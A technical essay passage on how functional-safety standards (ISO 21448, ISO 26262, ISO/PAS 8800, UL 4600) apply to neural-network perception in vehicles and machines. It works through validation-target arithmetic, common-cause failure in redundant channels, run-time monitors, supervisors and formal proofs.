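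*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) defines safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. The insufficiency may be in the specification, for instance if nobody considered people in wheelchairs, or in performance, as when a detector should recognise a person in bright glare but cannot.

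An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only when the car meets a triggering condition, such as low sun on a wet road. The reflection fills the lower half of the camera image and hides a pedestrian's legs, and the network does not recognise what is left, though it may work perfectly on the same road an hour later.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
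|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses a dry road at noon | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses a wet road in low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unforeseen situation that the car handles safely | Area 3: an unforeseen situation in which the car misses someone |

Developers try to make areas 2 and 3 small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. They reduce area 2 by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive itself. Area 3 is harder because nobody can list the scenarios in it. Testers have to search for them, and each one they find moves into area 2, where developers can deal with it.

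Engineers first specify the function, identify its hazards, look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and improve the design. They then plan the tests, evaluate the known scenarios and search for unknown ones. Before release, they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO's table of contents also lists later clauses on observing the cars in use and on a process for resolving problems that appear there.

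Two quantities connect these steps to the amount of testing. An acceptance criterion is the amount of risk that may remain, for example a number of injuries per hour of driving. A validation target is the amount of evidence needed to show that the car meets the criterion, for example a number of test hours without a dangerous miss.

### From low sun to a number of test hours

Suppose that a car steers and brakes by itself in town while a driver supervises. Its manufacturer decides to accept at most one serious injury to a pedestrian in 100 million hours of driving because of a missed detection, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Not every miss injures someone, so engineers estimate three further probabilities:

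- The missed pedestrian is in the car's path, and not on the pavement, in 5% of cases.
- When the pedestrian is in the path, neither the driver nor the pedestrian prevents a collision in 10% of cases.
- A collision causes serious injury in 20% of cases.

An annex to ISO 21448 gives a calculation of this kind, in which the accepted rate of harm is divided by the probabilities that lead from the behaviour to the harm:

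permitted misses per hour = 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁵

The car may therefore miss one pedestrian in 100,000 hours. Testers need 300,000 hours without a miss to show this at 95% confidence, based on the 3/λ formula for failure-free tests.

The engineers already suspect that low sun on a wet road is dangerous, so they test it separately. Suppose that the car spends 0.5% of its driving time in those conditions, and that the engineers reserve half of the permitted misses for them:

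0.5 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.005 = 0.001 misses per hour of glare

If the car meets ten pedestrians an hour in glare, it may miss no more than 1 in 10,000 of them. To show that it meets this limit, testers need 30,000 encounters without a miss, which would take 3,000 hours of driving in glare. On a test track with sprinklers and a strong lamp, they could stage one encounter a minute and finish in 500 hours.

Suppose a first trial shows that the network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in glare, ten times the limit. The manufacturer adds a radar. If the radar detects 95% of the pedestrians the network misses, the car misses 1 in 20,000, which is half the limit. But it would average 1.5 misses in the test's 30,000 encounters, so it would have only about a 22% chance of completing the test without a miss. If the radar detects 99% of the pedestrians the network misses, the chance rises to about 74%. A design therefore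 has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing the test.

The other half of the permitted misses covers everything else, including the unknown scenarios in area 3. For this half, the testers drive on ordinary roads and count every miss, whatever its cause. They need about 600,000 hours without one, which 300 cars could complete in 250 days at eight hours a day. The result puts an upper bound on the total danger from unforeseen scenarios without identifying any of them, if the test routes resemble the roads on which customers will drive.

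The target depends heavily on the three estimated probabilities. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers may become complacent when they think an assistance system is smarter than it is. If complacency made drivers react too late twice as often, 20% of the dangerous misses would lead to a collision instead of 10%, and the same network would have to be tested on ordinary roads for 1.2 million hours.

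### What replaces the level

SOTIF does not assign an ASIL to anything. Engineers may rate severity and controllability much as they do under ISO 26262, but they use the ratings to decide whether a hazardous event needs an acceptance criterion. If the event could hurt someone and people could not reliably avoid the harm, it needs one. The criterion and the validation target then take the place of the level:

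| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the hazard | A malfunction | A functional insufficiency and a triggering condition |
| How strict the requirement is | An ASIL from a table that all manufacturers share | An acceptance criterion that the manufacturer sets and justifies |
| Main evidence | Methods graded by ASIL, and hardware failure rates | Validation targets, tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones |

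The SOTIF approach has a clear advantage for learned components because developers can measure how often a network misses people, whereas many of the graded software methods do not apply to a network. SOTIF also requires a limit on the rate of dangerous behaviour and a test long enough to support that limit, which ISO 26262 never requires of ordinary software.

The disadvantage is that two manufacturers can set different limits for the same function. One principle they may use is that a new system should be at least as safe as what it replaces. One company might compare its car with the average driver and another with a sober, attentive driver, and the second company would need a much longer test.

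The two standards can also produce very different numbers for the same hazard. In the example, an assessor might assign ASIL C to the failure to brake. Random hardware failures must then violate the safety goal less than once in 10 million hours, while the network may miss a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours. Part of this hundredfold gap is reasonable because most missed pedestrians are not in the car's path, whereas a failed camera misses everyone until something detects the fault. Braband and Schäbe proposed adding the two rates together for railways, but neither road vehicle standard requires this.

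Annex D of ISO 21448, which is informative and so sets no requirements, includes a short section on machine learning. It treats data collection and training as stages that can introduce insufficiencies, for example through images that do not represent the roads where the car will drive. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on this section and adds guidance on safety requirements, safety analysis and evidence for learned components.

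### Three sources of harm in PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is the introduction to the published specification. It describes PAS 8800 as a tailoring or extension of both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle. The scope, as ISO summarises it, covers undesired behaviour from three sources:

| Source | Example in the pedestrian detector | Main basis for dealing with it |
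|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The network misses a person in glare | ISO 21448, as PAS 8800 extends it |
| Systematic error | A routine that resizes pictures cuts off the left edge | ISO 26262 |
| Random hardware error | An electrical disturbance alters a stored parameter | ISO 26262 |

The committee thereby avoided the dispute over whether a network fails at random or systematically. Failing to detect a person counts as an output insufficiency, which is a separate category. The boundary between output insufficiencies and development mistakes is not always sharp. For example, labelling a batch of pictures wrongly is a development mistake, but its effect is a network that misses people.

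*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how an assessor can divide a product between the standards. PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a whole and to the trained model. ISO 26262 applies to the complete vehicle function, to everything outside the AI system, and to parts inside it that are not models, such as the resizing routine. The paper's example, a network that estimates the charge in a car battery, needs only these two documents. A function that depends on cameras or other complex sensors also needs ISO 21448.

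PAS 8800 does not explicitly use the technology classes and usage levels of ISO/IEC TR 5469. Its introduction notes that AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient corresponds to class I, that the uses PAS 8800 covers correspond to levels A1, A2 and C, and that the levels can help developers work out requirements. A car maker therefore does not have to decide whether a pedestrian detector belongs to class II or class III, but it also does not get class III's warning that no adequate methods are known.

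### Deriving requirements for the network

PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. The vehicle's engineers do it under the other standards and pass some of the resulting safety requirements to the AI system's developers. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what the developers should take into account: these safety requirements, the functional requirements, a definition of the input space, the desired safety properties, the results of safety analyses, and any insufficiencies that appear in operation.

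The input space is the range of inputs that the system has to handle. Hawkins (2025) distinguishes the meaning of these inputs from their format in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI. The pedestrian detector's developers would describe the roads, weather and people that the car will meet (meaning) and the size and resolution of the images (format).

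They then turn the vehicle's requirement into one that they can test on the network. In the worked example, the car may miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in glare. If the radar detects 99% of the people whom the network misses, the network's own limit is

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/100

so it may miss 1 pedestrian in 100. This holds only if the radar really does detect 99% of those particular people. A figure from ordinary traffic would not be enough, because the same rain might impair both sensors.

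The developers also have to choose the unit of measurement. In Hawkins's example, a road-sign detector, a permitted number of missed stop signs leads to a minimum share of frames in which it must detect the sign, and then to a minimum mean average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. For pedestrians, a better requirement than detection in 95% of frames would be detection in at least three of any ten successive frames, for all but 1 pedestrian in 100. A network could meet the 95% requirement while missing one pedestrian in 20 in every frame.

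According to Hawkins, each refined requirement must trace back to a safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a cause of an insufficiency. The developers must justify that the refined requirements are sufficient. If the network does not fully meet them, or meets them for only part of the input space, the developers must tell the vehicle's engineers. Skoglund and colleagues give possible responses, such as restricting the operating conditions or adding a different kind of sensor. The requirements may therefore change several times before release, whereas the V model of ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component completely before they build it.

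### Requirements on data, design and testing

PAS 8800 contains binding requirements on data because images replace much of the specification. Hawkins reports that developers must define a life cycle for each data set, from gathering through verification to maintenance. They must analyse what the data lack, why, and whether each gap could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. They must then set requirements for the data set that prevent or mitigate these gaps, and link each one to the safety requirements it supports.

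Such an analysis for low sun might show that only 40 of 100,000 training pictures contain a pedestrian in front of a wet, reflecting road, perhaps because the camera cars drove mainly around midday. The developers might then send the cars out at sunrise after rain and add synthetic glare to existing pictures. They would still have to show that synthetic glare affects the network the same way real glare does.

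Under the design requirements, developers must first justify that the chosen AI technology can meet the safety requirements. They must then select architectural measures, such as a second sensor, and development measures, such as training on distorted images, and argue that the combination is effective. The annex on these measures covers redundancy, detection of unfamiliar inputs, training for robustness, and maps showing which parts of an image influenced the output.

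Developers must also examine the differences between the training computers and the one in the car. Engineers often round a network's parameters to save memory before installing it, and this rounding can change its answers near the borderline between "person" and "no person", so test results from the training computer may not hold for the rounded version.

Testing covers the separate AI components and the complete AI system. Each test needs a pass criterion, and the tests must "adequately verify" the requirements within the input space. Skoglund and colleagues suggest combining traditional tests with statistical ones, tests with noisy inputs, and searches that use the network's mathematics to find inputs on which it fails. The specification's clauses on operation after release cover field data, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and renewed approval after retraining.

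### Whether the ASIL reaches the network

Under ISO 26262, each safety goal receives an ASIL, and the safety requirements derived from that goal inherit it. PAS 8800 adds a step in which the vehicle's engineers allocate some of these requirements to the AI system. An ASIL C requirement to brake for pedestrians therefore keeps that level when it reaches the developers of the network.

The requirements at that level then differ by component. The processor must meet the hardware targets for ASIL C, and programmers must write the resizing routine with the methods that Part 6 recommends at that level. Hawkins confirms that ISO 26262 remains binding for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults".

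The ASIL has almost no effect on the requirements for the trained parameters. Hawkins restates only some of the requirements in PAS 8800, those on deriving safety requirements, design, data and verification, and none of these becomes stricter as the ASIL rises. The ASIL can have an indirect effect through one of them, which requires developers to derive test cases with an appropriate combination of methods from Part 6. In the 2018 edition, the table of those methods gives the same recommendations for ASIL B, C and D, and slightly more lenient ones for ASIL A.

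On this evidence, the AI system's requirements inherit an ASIL, but the ASIL does not determine how many images the developers need, how low the error rate must be or which training methods they should use. The same wording applies to ASIL B and ASIL D detectors. An assessor would presumably expect a more convincing argument for ASIL D, but has no table showing how much more convincing it should be.

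A manufacturer can reduce the safety requirements on the network by adding a simple conventional monitor or by splitting the ASIL between redundant elements. In the battery example, the monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. Skoglund and colleagues stress that the monitor must be able to intervene whenever the network fails, whatever the type of failure; otherwise, some safety requirements stay with the network. This is much harder to achieve for a pedestrian detector, because a simple program cannot tell whether the picture contains a person.

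### The assurance argument

Under PAS 8800, the final judgement rests on an assurance argument that the AI system's remaining risk is acceptable. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the network meets its safety requirements on the roads where the car may drive itself. Supporting claims might be that the requirements cover all known triggering conditions, the data are suitable, and the tests reached their targets. The developers attach evidence to each claim and state their assumptions, such as the 99% figure for the radar.

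An annex gives an example of such an argument for supervised learning, which trains on labelled data. It also shows how developers can attach a further argument to a weak point. In the example, they could support the radar claim by explaining why the radar's misses do not coincide with the camera's. A clause covers both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, because test results alone do not show that the requirements were the right ones.

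UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, relies even more on such an argument. It covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The manufacturer must set out the argument and its evidence in a safety case and have it assessed independently. The standard gives long lists of topics that the case must address, including machine learning, and the manufacturer must justify leaving any out. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that could show after release that a claim in the safety case is false, such as the number of pedestrians the car detected too late. It assigns no integrity levels and sets no minimum number of test miles. The lists make it harder to forget a hazard, but the manufacturer still decides how much risk is acceptable and must defend that decision.

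ISO/TS 5083 (2025) is a technical specification for automated driving systems. Barnaby Simkin's slides *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) describe its approach in draft. The specification starts from general safety goals and covers design, verification and validation, mainly for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions, with or without a human ready to take over. It follows a technical report, ISO/TR 4804 (2020), which included an annex on deep neural networks. Annex B of TS 5083 applies PAS 8800 to automated driving. TS 5083 thus helps connect the behaviour of the whole vehicle with the requirements on its neural networks, which PAS 8800 takes as given.

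### Who decides how much evidence is enough

The original project proposal, BSI's *Road Vehicles — Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, committed the project to addressing any gaps in ISO 26262 concerning the safe implementation of AI components. In 2017, as Salay and colleagues noted, ISO 26262 did not address what is distinctive about learned software. The committee has largely succeeded in covering the missing topics. Developers now have requirements for data sets, a way to classify a network's errors and an example of a safety argument for learned components.

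*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that PAS 8800 starts too late in the process because it assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. According to the paper, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not provide this translation for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a human must take over on request. Developers can therefore follow all three documents and still lack a target for the AI component.

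The difficulty in the worked example is in choosing the inputs, since the arithmetic from 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour to 30,000 staged encounters takes only a few lines. The manufacturer chose the 10⁻⁸, estimated the three probabilities and decided to reserve half of the permitted misses for glare. Slightly more favourable choices at each step could reduce the test to a small fraction of its length, and no table in the standards would show that they were wrong.

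The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 concedes that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because applications vary so much and the technology is changing quickly. These are good reasons not to set one number for both battery estimators and pedestrian detectors, but weaker reasons for having no grading by risk at all, since ISO 26262 covers equally varied ordinary software and still grades its methods from ASIL A to ASIL D.

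Those graded methods do not guarantee a particular failure rate, but they give assessors a common minimum and a reason to reject a project that falls below it. The requirements that Hawkins restates use words such as "sufficient" and "appropriate", so an assessor who finds the evidence inadequate has to argue the point anew for each project, and a company that pays its own assessor may win that argument more easily.

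*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of large language models in vehicles and finds that the existing solutions in PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for them. One example is a model that answers so slowly that the car steers late. Another is value alignment, which means making a model act in line with human values, and which PAS 8800 covers in only a few short sections. The car maker may also have no access to the internals of a model that another company trained, and PAS 8800 excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle.

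### The next editions

ISO is revising all three documents. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262's software part remains current after a review in 2024, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018). In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, an early forecast, the certification company UL expected the third edition in 2027 and said that it would adapt Part 6 to machine learning. A draft of Part 6 now exists. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a 12-week vote on Part 8, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026. The scopes of both drafts still exclude nominal performance, so even with better guidance on learned components, the third edition would leave the missed pedestrian to ISO 21448. Work on a second edition of that standard began on 14 October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles* (2025).

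PAS 8800 is to become a full international standard in several parts. In March 2026 ISO received a proposal for the full standard, and later that month it dropped a proposal for a second part in the lighter PAS format. It registered the standard's first two parts as projects on 7 October. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to set more detailed requirements for machine learning.

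DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), a separate technical report on which work began in June, may cover in more depth how much evidence is enough. Work on another report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), began on the same day. Technical reports contain no requirements, so any metrics would become binding only if a later part of the new standard, a regulator or a customer adopted them.

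## Experiments with redundancy, monitoring and formal proof

A car maker that adds radar to a camera-based pedestrian detector hopes the radar will detect people whom the camera's neural network misses. If it does, neither part has to be as reliable as the whole car. Engineers have long used such redundancy to build dependable systems from imperfect hardware. It is attractive for neural networks too, because few companies can test one for the millions of hours that the higher SILs require. The benefit depends on how often the parts fail at the same time.

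### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose the factory installs a second camera with a differently trained network, and the blade stops if either network detects a person. Engineers call each route from sensor to decision a channel. Each channel misses 1 person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels miss the same person is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

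Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a cloud of steam. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051, or about 1 in 20,000

Almost all of this comes from the first term, common cause failures. The second term, which the designers worked to reduce, now contributes little.

| Share of misses with a common cause | People whom both channels miss |
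|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 25% | about 1 in 4,000 |

A third camera would not improve the 1 in 20,000 if steam obscures its view too. It would let the company use majority voting, in which the blade stops only when at least two of the three channels detect a person. This reduces unnecessary stops, but the blade also fails to stop for a person whenever any two channels miss them.

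Different kinds of sensors share fewer causes of failure, since steam that hides a person from a camera may not hide them from a radar. They can still fail together for reasons unrelated to the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the vehicle combines its sensors' readings, and calibration faults that shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally.

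Testers can measure the share of misses common to both channels, but it takes as long as testing the pair directly. To show with 95% confidence that the second channel repeats no more than 1% of the first channel's misses, the second channel must catch all of about 300 people the first one missed. If the first channel misses 1 person in 1,000, collecting 300 misses takes about 300,000 entries. The pair would then miss at most 1 person in 100,000, and by the 3/n formula, showing this by testing the pair as a single system takes the same 300,000 entries. Redundancy therefore shortens the test only if testers assume that the channels fail independently or have other evidence that they do. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify this assumption at very low failure rates, and that the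 subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem before anyone proposed redundant networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

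Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program that had already passed several million tests. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on some inputs eight programs failed at once. Even if each program had failed on 1% of inputs, eight independent failures would coincide only about once in five billion tests. The number of inputs on which more than one program failed was also substantially higher than it would be if the programs failed independently.

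Knight and Leveson had expected this, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

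Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI programs in place of the students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points lie almost in a line. Changing the language or the AI model often made no difference. Among the 146 pairs of versions that were written in different languages and both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

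Majority voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single version to 131, about a factor of three. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average would have been less than one, a reduction by a factor of several hundred. A threefold gain may justify the cost of two extra versions, but it does not move a function up a SIL, since each band spans a factor of ten.

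### How often networks share errors

Two networks have even more in common than two students, because developers often train them on the same public pictures with the same labels. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how much the errors of several object detectors overlapped on 2,000 pictures from a car's front camera in a driving simulator. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors.

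They report how often both detectors in a pair are wrong about an object and how often at least one is. Adding these two figures and halving the sum gives the pair's average error rate, and squaring that average gives roughly the overlap to expect from independent errors:

| Pair of detectors | Average error rate | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD (different designs) | 19.6% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
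| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR (different designs) | 18.5% | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 20.3% | 4.1% | 15.6% |

A second detector from the same family added little, because it repeated about three quarters of the first one's errors. Detectors of different designs had fewer errors in common, though even FCOS and SSD shared over a third. Nagao and Machida also added detectors one at a time, and the share of objects on which all of them erred fell from 19.4% with one detector to 9.6%, 6.8%, 5.0% and 4.4% with five. If five detectors as good as the first made errors independently, all five would err on about 0.03% of objects.

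*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for other AI models. Their errors were positively correlated in at least 89% of 498 combinations of two models and a data set, and the average correlation between the models' outputs was about 0.25 in one comparison. For two channels with the same miss rate p and correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is

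p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.25, this is about 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000, the same as in the last row of the factory camera's table. The models in both papers make errors far more often than 1 in 1,000, and nobody knows whether rarer errors overlap as much. But the measurements give a designer no reason to assume an overlap of 1% or less.

### Six channels on a driverless train

In their obstacle detection study, Peleska and colleagues use redundancy to reach SIL 3. Their design for a freight train has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train keeps going only if all three modules report a clear track, so unless the hardware that combines the results is faulty, the system misses an obstacle only when all six channels miss it.

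The calculation starts from poor channels. Peleska and colleagues assume that each one misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggest that neither technique yet gets below 2%. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle or loses its view twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour:

one module: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

three modules: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

hazard rate: 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

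The design therefore appears to be almost 300 times better than the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) note in an earlier version of the analysis, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, that sensor and voter faults contribute little to the total. The result is therefore little more than 0.04 multiplied by itself six times, which is correct only if all six channels fail independently.

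Peleska and colleagues support this assumption in three ways. Within a module, the channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. If fog, snow or a sandstorm obscures the cameras' view, the researchers expect at least one channel to detect that its pictures contain no recognisable shapes and to trigger an emergency stop. For the remaining errors, they propose a statistical test. An algorithm marks the pixels that led to each channel's output, and the developers check whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. If the sets are not independent, they retrain the network.

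They report no result from this test, and it probably does not measure the right thing. Two working channels should both respond to the pixels that show the obstacle, so their explanations should be related. Safety depends on how often both channels miss the same obstacle, which developers can count directly.

The design has very little room for shared errors. At two obstacles a day, the SIL 3 limit allows the train to miss about 1.2 obstacles in a million. A single channel misses 40,000 in a million, so the six channels may have only about 1 in 33,000 of those misses in common. If they share 1%, the hazard rate is

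0.01 × 0.04 × 2/24 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is more than 300 times the limit. Nagao and Machida's five detectors shared 4.4 of the first detector's 19.4 percentage points of error, or 23%. The train's mixture of networks and conventional image processing may well do better, but it would have to do thousands of times better.

Peleska and colleagues also point out that EN 50129, the European railway standard for safety-related electronics, lets designers take credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults. They therefore propose to certify the detection function using UL 4600 and ISO 21448, which take into account errors caused by imperfect training.

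### A robot that people can approach

*KoARob*, by Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif at the University of Augsburg, describes a redundant system that they built and tried with people. An industrial robot lifts returned parcels from a pallet onto a table, where a worker opens and sorts them. Five stereo cameras watch the worker. Three neural networks of different designs estimate where the worker's joints are, and the robot stops if any joint comes too close. The robot must stay farther from the head than from the hands, a distinction that a light curtain could not make.

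The researchers labelled 1,100 pictures of 10 people to measure reliability. On their own, two of the networks missed some people entirely, and all three misplaced some joints by more than half a metre. The researchers then merged the outputs, so that the robot had to avoid every position any network predicted. The merged system placed every joint within 30 centimetres of its true position. Bermuth and colleagues conclude that it can detect people and their joints "with 100% reliability", but add that they have shown this only for a short time.

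That time was very short. The labelled pictures follow each other at ten per second within each sequence, so 1,100 of them cover at most 110 seconds. By the 3/t formula for 95% confidence, they support a mean time between dangerous failures of at least

110 seconds ÷ 3 ≈ 37 seconds

The trial itself lasted longer, but Bermuth and colleagues do not state its length, and the rest of it has no labels, so nobody can tell how many joints the system misplaced there. Successive pictures of the same worker are also not independent. If each person counts as one trial, the system could still fail for up to 26% of people after ten successes.

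Two further details weaken the claim. The 30 centimetres is the smallest distance that covers every joint in these pictures, not a limit the researchers set beforehand, and any finite set of pictures has such a distance. Also, to save work, one of the three networks proposed each label before a person corrected it, so a mistake the person overlooked would count as a correct answer.

Bermuth and colleagues acknowledge that their system is still some distance from certification. They assess it under ISO 13849, a machinery standard that grades safety functions from performance level a to e, and find that the robot needs level d, which covers the same hourly failure rates as SIL 2. They rate their design in the lowest structural category because the three networks merge into one channel and the distance check has no backup. They say they would also need to show a mean time to dangerous failure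 of at least three years. Doing so at 95% confidence takes nine years of operation without a failure, which 90 identical robots could complete in about five weeks. Testing the SIL 2 failure rate directly would take 3 million hours.

The experiment does provide useful evidence that different network designs can compensate for each other's errors in a controlled room, where the employer chooses the lighting, clothing and camera positions. But a more cautious rule, stopping the robot whenever the three networks disagreed, would have stopped it in 21% of the pictures.

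### A conventional supervisor

A designer can avoid most of these difficulties by making a safety claim that doesn't depend on the network. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes a design, sometimes called a Simplex architecture, in which the AI controls the machine as long as its actions stay within safe limits. A monitor checks each action, and a switch hands control to a simpler channel if an action might breach those limits. Engineers develop the monitor and the switch by traditional methods, so the SIL can be assigned to those parts. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists a similar supervision function among its measures.

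In the factory, the network could detect people up to five metres away and slow the blade as they approach. A laser scanner would stop the blade if anything came within two metres. Suppose the scanner, switch and brake have 2 dangerous failures in ten million hours and are tested yearly, like the hardware behind the fence. If the network misses one person a year who walks up to the running blade, a hazardous event occurs about once in 1,100 years. If the network stops working and people walk up all day, hazardous events can be only about twice as frequent, because they cannot outnumber the dangerous failures of the scanner, switch and brake, which occur about once in 570 years. This limit holds however bad the network becomes, even after retraining, and is a far stronger guarantee than any test of the network can provide.

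The guarantee assumes that a working supervisor always recognises danger, which is easy only when a simple measurement defines danger. A scanner cannot distinguish a person from a trolley. If the company bought the network so that trolleys could pass without stopping the blade, a scanner that stops it for everything removes that benefit. A pedestrian detector has the same problem. Rueß and Burton therefore think the pattern suits only a rather small class of systems and does not support the autonomy for which people want AI.

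### Splitting an ASIL

Car makers have a formal rule for dividing a requirement between redundant parts, called ASIL decomposition. ISO 26262 permits these splits, where QM stands for ordinary quality management:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

If D counts as 4, C as 3, B as 2, A as 1 and QM as 0, every split adds up to the original level. The numerical targets for random hardware failures do not change, so the split relaxes only the rules for avoiding systematic faults.

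Suppose a car has an ASIL C requirement to brake for pedestrians. Its maker could assign ASIL C to a radar channel and QM to the camera's network. The network then needs no safety argument of its own, much as it would need none under a supervisor, but the radar must meet the whole requirement. Alternatively, the maker could give one channel ASIL B and the other ASIL A, so that both contribute to the safety claim.

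The second option is poorly suited to a network. ISO 26262 requires each part to fulfil the original requirement by itself, and a network that misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in low sun does not do so. The car maker must also analyse possible common causes of failure to show that the parts are sufficiently independent. In circuits and ordinary code, engineers can look for a shared power supply or library, but two networks may fail together because the same type of pedestrian is missing from both sets of training pictures, which a wiring diagram does not show. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the ASIL has almost no effect on the requirements for trained parameters, so reducing the network's share from C to A saves little work and does not change its miss rate.

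### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A run-time monitor checks the network itself. One type compares each new picture with the training data and stops the machine if the picture looks too different. The developers choose the threshold for "too different", and a stricter one accepts fewer unfamiliar pictures but causes more unnecessary stops. Researchers often report results at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, the monitor would then reject 5,400 familiar ones every hour. In a factory, the developers would have to loosen the threshold or require several rejections in a row before the machine stops, and either change would make the monitor miss more unfamiliar pictures.

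For a safety claim, the important figure is the share of the network's dangerous errors that the monitor catches. If the network misses 1 person in 1,000, the monitor must catch 99.9% of those misses to reduce the rate to 1 in a million. The monitor's score on unfamiliar pictures does not measure this share, because the network can also miss someone in a picture that looks ordinary.

Another type of monitor compares two models and raises an alarm when they disagree, as in the Augsburg system's cautious mode. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports how well this works for probes, simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activity. Disagreement revealed on average 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors. In the other cases, both probes were wrong together, so no alarm would have sounded. A monitor that caught 40% of the factory network's misses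 would reduce them from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,700.

Monitors are more useful against conditions that affect many pictures in a row, such as a dirty lens or a failed lamp. A monitor that misses the change in one picture can still detect it in the thousands that follow, provided that its errors on successive pictures are not all the same. The operational profile on which the test results depend is then less likely to change unnoticed.

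### What a proof about a network proves

Tests and monitors deal with one input at a time, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a specified set, including those that nobody would think to test. The proof typically establishes that a network's output stays within certain bounds across that set.

A network with one input and two hidden units illustrates the method. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

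a = max(0, 2x − 1), b = max(0, 1 − 2x), output = a + b

A quick calculation that bounds each unit separately puts both a and b between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. To prove a tighter bound, the program splits the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, then a is 0 and the output is 1 − 2x, which is at most 1. If x is larger, then b is 0 and the output is 2x − 1, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, so the output never exceeds 1.

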